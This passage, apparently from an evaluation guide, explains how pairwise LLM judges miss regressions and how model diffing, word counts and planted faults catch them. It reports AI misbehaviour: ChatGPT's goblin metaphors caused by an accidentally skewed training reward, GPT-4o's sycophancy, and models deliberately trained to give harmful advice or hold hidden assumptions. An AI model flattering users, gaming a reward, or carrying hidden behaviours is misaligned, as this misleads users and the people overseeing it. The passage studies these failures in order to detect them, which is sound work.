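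GPT-4o-mini did even worse when it compared pairs of correct programs, with an F1 score of 0.15 for both speed and memory use. The F1 score combines how many real differences a judge finds with how many of its claims are right, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and current judges would probably catch more of the incorrect programs. But a program's speed depends on details that even a good reader may misjudge, and running the code also shows how fast it is.

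Running the code also exposed regressions in well-known updates. Abbassi and colleagues found that GPT-4o left out required imports or declarations more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, they measured a 52% regression. An import is a single line at the top of a program, but leaving it out can stop otherwise excellent code from running.

False facts cause the same problem when the judge has no source to check them against, as with the shop's refund limit. Missing facts are even harder to notice, because every sentence in the response may be true. Suppose both versions correctly approve a refund, but only the baseline mentions that the customer has to return the kettle in its original box. The candidate's answer is shorter and contains no errors, but the customer may throw away the box and lose the refund.

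*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges notice such omissions and other flaws. GPT-4o turned correct answers from six question sets into short explanations, then wrote a flawed version of each with an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. For most kinds of flaw, most judges picked the better version more than 90% of the time.

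The researchers then built 139 harder pairs, without using the judges' earlier mistakes to choose them.

| Judge | All hard pairs | Invented facts | Missing qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

*Accuracy of five of the seven judges on the hard pairs, from Li and colleagues. Guessing would give 50%.*

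Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall, but it usually preferred the answer that left out a qualification. Five of the seven judges scored below 40% on these pairs, perhaps because an answer without caveats seems more direct. Each score is uncertain because there were only 30 such pairs, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 23% to 52%. The result is still a good reason not to choose a judge by overall accuracy if a missing warning would be a serious problem.

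When a judge can't confirm a fault from the responses alone, a developer can run code, compare figures with a database or give the judge the relevant documents. A list of required points helps the judge find omissions. For the refund example, the list might include the 30-day limit, the original box and the proof of purchase, and the judge would check each response for all three. If no document settles the question, the developer needs an expert.

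### Habits that show only across many responses

A judge normally sees each comparison on its own, so it can't notice that the candidate has used the same joke in the previous 40 answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this kind of repetition. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, but the habit became hard to miss over several generations of models.

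Counting words revealed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A developer can automate this by counting every word in both versions' responses and listing those whose use has changed most, which can reveal changes in words that nobody thought to check.

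The habit came mainly from a training reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. It therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Counting words separately for each personality would have made the source easy to find.

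Loss of variety is even harder for a pairwise judge to see. Suppose users ask for a name for a new bakery. The baseline suggests many different names, while the candidate almost always suggests "The Golden Crumb". It is a good name, so the candidate may win every comparison, even though hundreds of bakers will receive the same suggestion. To detect this, the developer can send the same prompt to each version 50 times and count the different answers.

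Word counts and repeated prompts still look for particular kinds of change. Model diffing searches for systematic differences between two models without deciding beforehand what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that works from the responses alone:

1. Run both models on 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat.
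2. Show each pair of responses to a language model and ask it to list the differences, without asking which response is better.
3. Group similar differences together and summarise each group as a claim, such as "Model A uses more tables".
4. Discard the claim if fewer than 65% of the differences in the group point to the same model.
5. Check the remaining claims on 500 new prompts. Record how often the behaviour appears and how often it appears more strongly in the expected model.

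They compared this with a method that passes both sets of responses through a third model and looks for differences in that model's internal activity. Both methods found similar behaviours, but the first described them in more useful terms. For example, the first reported that a model used tables to organise information, while the second reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw those tables.

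The first test used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. The claim about unethical, dangerous or harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of 500, but it pointed to the right model every time. Even if the model had lost all 17 comparisons, its win share would have fallen by less than 2 points. A pairwise judge would probably have noticed a general decline anyway, because the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68. But the developer couldn't have learned from a low win share that some of the advice was dangerous.

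Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview and found undocumented changes. The share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. They confirmed both increases by counting the formatting symbols.

Neither change is necessarily a regression. A table may help someone compare phones but be useless in an app that reads answers aloud. Model diffing identifies the change, and the developer has to decide whether it matters. The claims also need checking. For the two Gemini versions, the first method's claims pointed to the right model only 63% of the time on average, and the second method's 72%.

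The method can miss lost variety too, because it starts with differences between two individual responses. It would detect the repeated bakery name only if the language model listed that name as a difference often enough to form a group. Repeating prompts is still a more direct way to test for lost variety.

### Faults that leave no trace in the text

Two models can give identical responses to one prompt and still behave very differently in other situations. Suppose a candidate has started to assume that every customer lives in the United Kingdom. Both it and the baseline give the correct 30-day limit for an ordinary refund, so a judge can't infer the assumption from those answers. It matters only when a customer in another country asks about their legal rights.

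Kempf and colleagues ran into this problem with a version of Gemma 2 9B from an earlier study. The model had been trained to assume that the user was a woman. Neither diffing method found this assumption. Both reported that the model gave shorter and less detailed answers, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

To find out why, the researchers asked the model questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" It did show the assumption, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. The researchers collected 200 responses to each of these from both the altered model and the original. Fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, and the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant.

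The judge also added noise. Two answers about travel in Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female user. A better judge would have helped little, because the responses contained almost no evidence of the altered behaviour.

Targeted prompts can reveal a hidden assumption. The developer can ask both versions the same question several times, changing or omitting one detail, such as the customer's country or gender. If the candidate's answer when gender is omitted always matches its answer for women, it is probably assuming the customer is a woman. Someone has to suspect the assumption before they can write these prompts.

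Evaluators can also compare the models' internal activity instead of their responses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does this with a tool that learns a shared dictionary of internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper's version reserves some features for each model and shares the rest between them. The reserved features are candidates for what has changed.

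A tool that compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B found a feature in Qwen linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how Qwen answered questions on politically sensitive topics in China. The tool also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that made the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. It had not been told to look for either feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this kind of comparison could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but they didn't test that. The method also requires access to both models' internal activity, which a company doesn't have when it uses someone else's model through an online service. In an artificial test with known differences, their tool found more of them than earlier tools did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Internal comparison is therefore best for finding possible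 regressions, which the developer can then check with targeted prompts.

### Planting regressions to test the gate

A developer can plant faults to measure which ones a gate catches. The faults should vary in how bad they are in a single response and in how many responses contain them. In the refund example, a mild fault might be failing to mention the original box, a moderate one giving the limit as 31 days, and a severe one promising a refund to everyone.

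The test works like this:

1. Take prompts that the baseline answers acceptably, and collect two responses to each from the baseline.
2. Plant a fault of known severity in one of the two responses. Use only one kind of fault at a time.
3. Have people check a sample to make sure that the altered responses are really worse.
4. Make harmless changes to other responses, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The gate shouldn't react to these.
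5. Run the judge in both orders and record how often the altered response wins. About 100 pairs for each kind and severity of fault will estimate this to within about 10 points.
6. Mix altered and unaltered responses so that the fault appears in 5%, 10% or 20% of them, and put the results through the gate's full decision rule.

A developer can estimate the results in advance with the formula from the start of this section. The table below assumes 1,000 decisive pairs and the non-inferiority gate described earlier, with its 45% limit.

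| Planted fault | In 5% of responses | In 10% | In 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (wins 10% of its comparisons) | 48% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| Mild (wins 40% of its comparisons) | 81% | 72% | 48% |

*Calculated chance that the gate ships the faulty version. An unchanged version would ship about 89% of the time.*

This gate reliably stops a severe fault that appears in a fifth of responses, but it lets a mild one through nearly half the time. If that is unacceptable, the developer needs a targeted check for the mild fault, because running enough prompts to detect it from the win share would be expensive.

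A fault is much easier to spot when nothing else differs between two responses, so the second step uses two separate responses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant small errors in good responses by swapping a cause with its effect, replacing a name, reversing a condition or removing a crucial detail. In one example, a database command deleted all accounts instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, preferred the original to the damaged copy in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases.

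The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash revise each damaged response twice, once with feedback that explained the error and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision with feedback fixed the error. The two revisions now also differed in wording and style, and the judge preferred the corrected one in just 54.6% of those cases. Another analysis suggested that stylistic changes had distracted the judge.

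These 205 errors were unusually hard, because Gemini 3 Flash had failed to find them without help. When the smaller Qwen3 8B made the revisions, the same judge was right in 80.9% of comparable cases. A judge may therefore be weakest on errors that models of similar ability also miss. This is a concern when a release test uses a judge closely related to the candidate.

On faults from real conversations, the judge was right in only 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash made the revisions and 54% when Qwen3 8B did. These figures are less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the fault agreed poorly with human reviewers (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

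The human check in step 3 matters because altering a response to plant a fault doesn't always make it worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that 92% of a sample of altered answers to difficult technical prompts were invalid, but only 59% of altered creative writing was. A judge that calls a tie between a story and an equally good altered copy hasn't missed a regression.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) planted five kinds of fault in responses, each at two strengths. The edits removed the end of a response, shuffled its sentences, changed its numbers, deleted names or padded it with repetition. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, compared each edited response with the original in both orders. Excluding ties, it picked the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. These results combine both strengths, so they don't show how much easier the stronger faults were to detect. Each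 language also had only ten original responses.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) planted four kinds of defect, ranked by how hard they were to notice, in 134 correct programs from a coding contest. It also included matching edits that didn't change what a program does. Four judges scored all 555 altered programs, producing 2,220 results. A judge that already considered the original program wrong shouldn't get credit for rejecting the altered copy, so the main analysis counted only the 1,507 results where the same judge had given the original a score of at least 0.5.

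Hassell and colleagues show why ordinary accuracy can't replace this kind of test. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 96% to 98% of solutions correctly. But when the researchers damaged solutions that the judges had accepted, the judges detected only 41% to 68% of the damage. The detection rate also depended on which model had planted the faults, so developers should compare judges on the same set of planted faults.

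Their tool plants damage only for judges that score responses separately. In a pairwise test, a damaged response may still be better than the other one, so the judge can be right to prefer it. Using two baseline responses reduces this problem because they are equally good on average. The developer can also have each pair judged before planting the damage and measure how much the verdict changes.

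Planting faults by hand takes time, and people tend to plant the ones they already expect. *SANE* (Ludwick, 2026) automates the work with software that reads the judge's instructions, identifies what the judge should be able to detect, and generates tests for it. The software produced 3.7 times as many valid kinds of test as an earlier tool and found weaknesses in judges in all five areas tested. When the tests covered whether a text is faithful to its source, the software's ranking of 11 judges had a correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the earlier tool's ranking.

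*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) tests judges on software design diagrams with planted defects and measures the share of defects each judge finds. A release team can measure this share for each type of defect and repeat the test whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

### What to use alongside the judge

| Class of regression | Chance that a pairwise judge notices | What catches it instead |
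|---|---|---|
| Plain faults, such as a broken format or a needless refusal | High for refusals, uncertain for formats | Code that checks the format, and a direct question about refusals |
| Liked faults, such as flattery | Low, and the fault may count as a win | A targeted question, expert testers and monitoring after release |
| Unconfirmed faults, such as a false fact, a missing warning or faulty code | High if the judge can spot the error, but close to chance for subtle omissions | Running the code, source documents, lists of required points and experts |
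| Habits, such as an overused word or less varied answers | Low | Word counts, repeated prompts and model diffing |
| Hidden faults, such as an assumption about the user | None while the responses show no difference | Prompts that change one detail, and comparison of the models' internal activity |

*Rough estimates for a judge that is asked only which response is better.*
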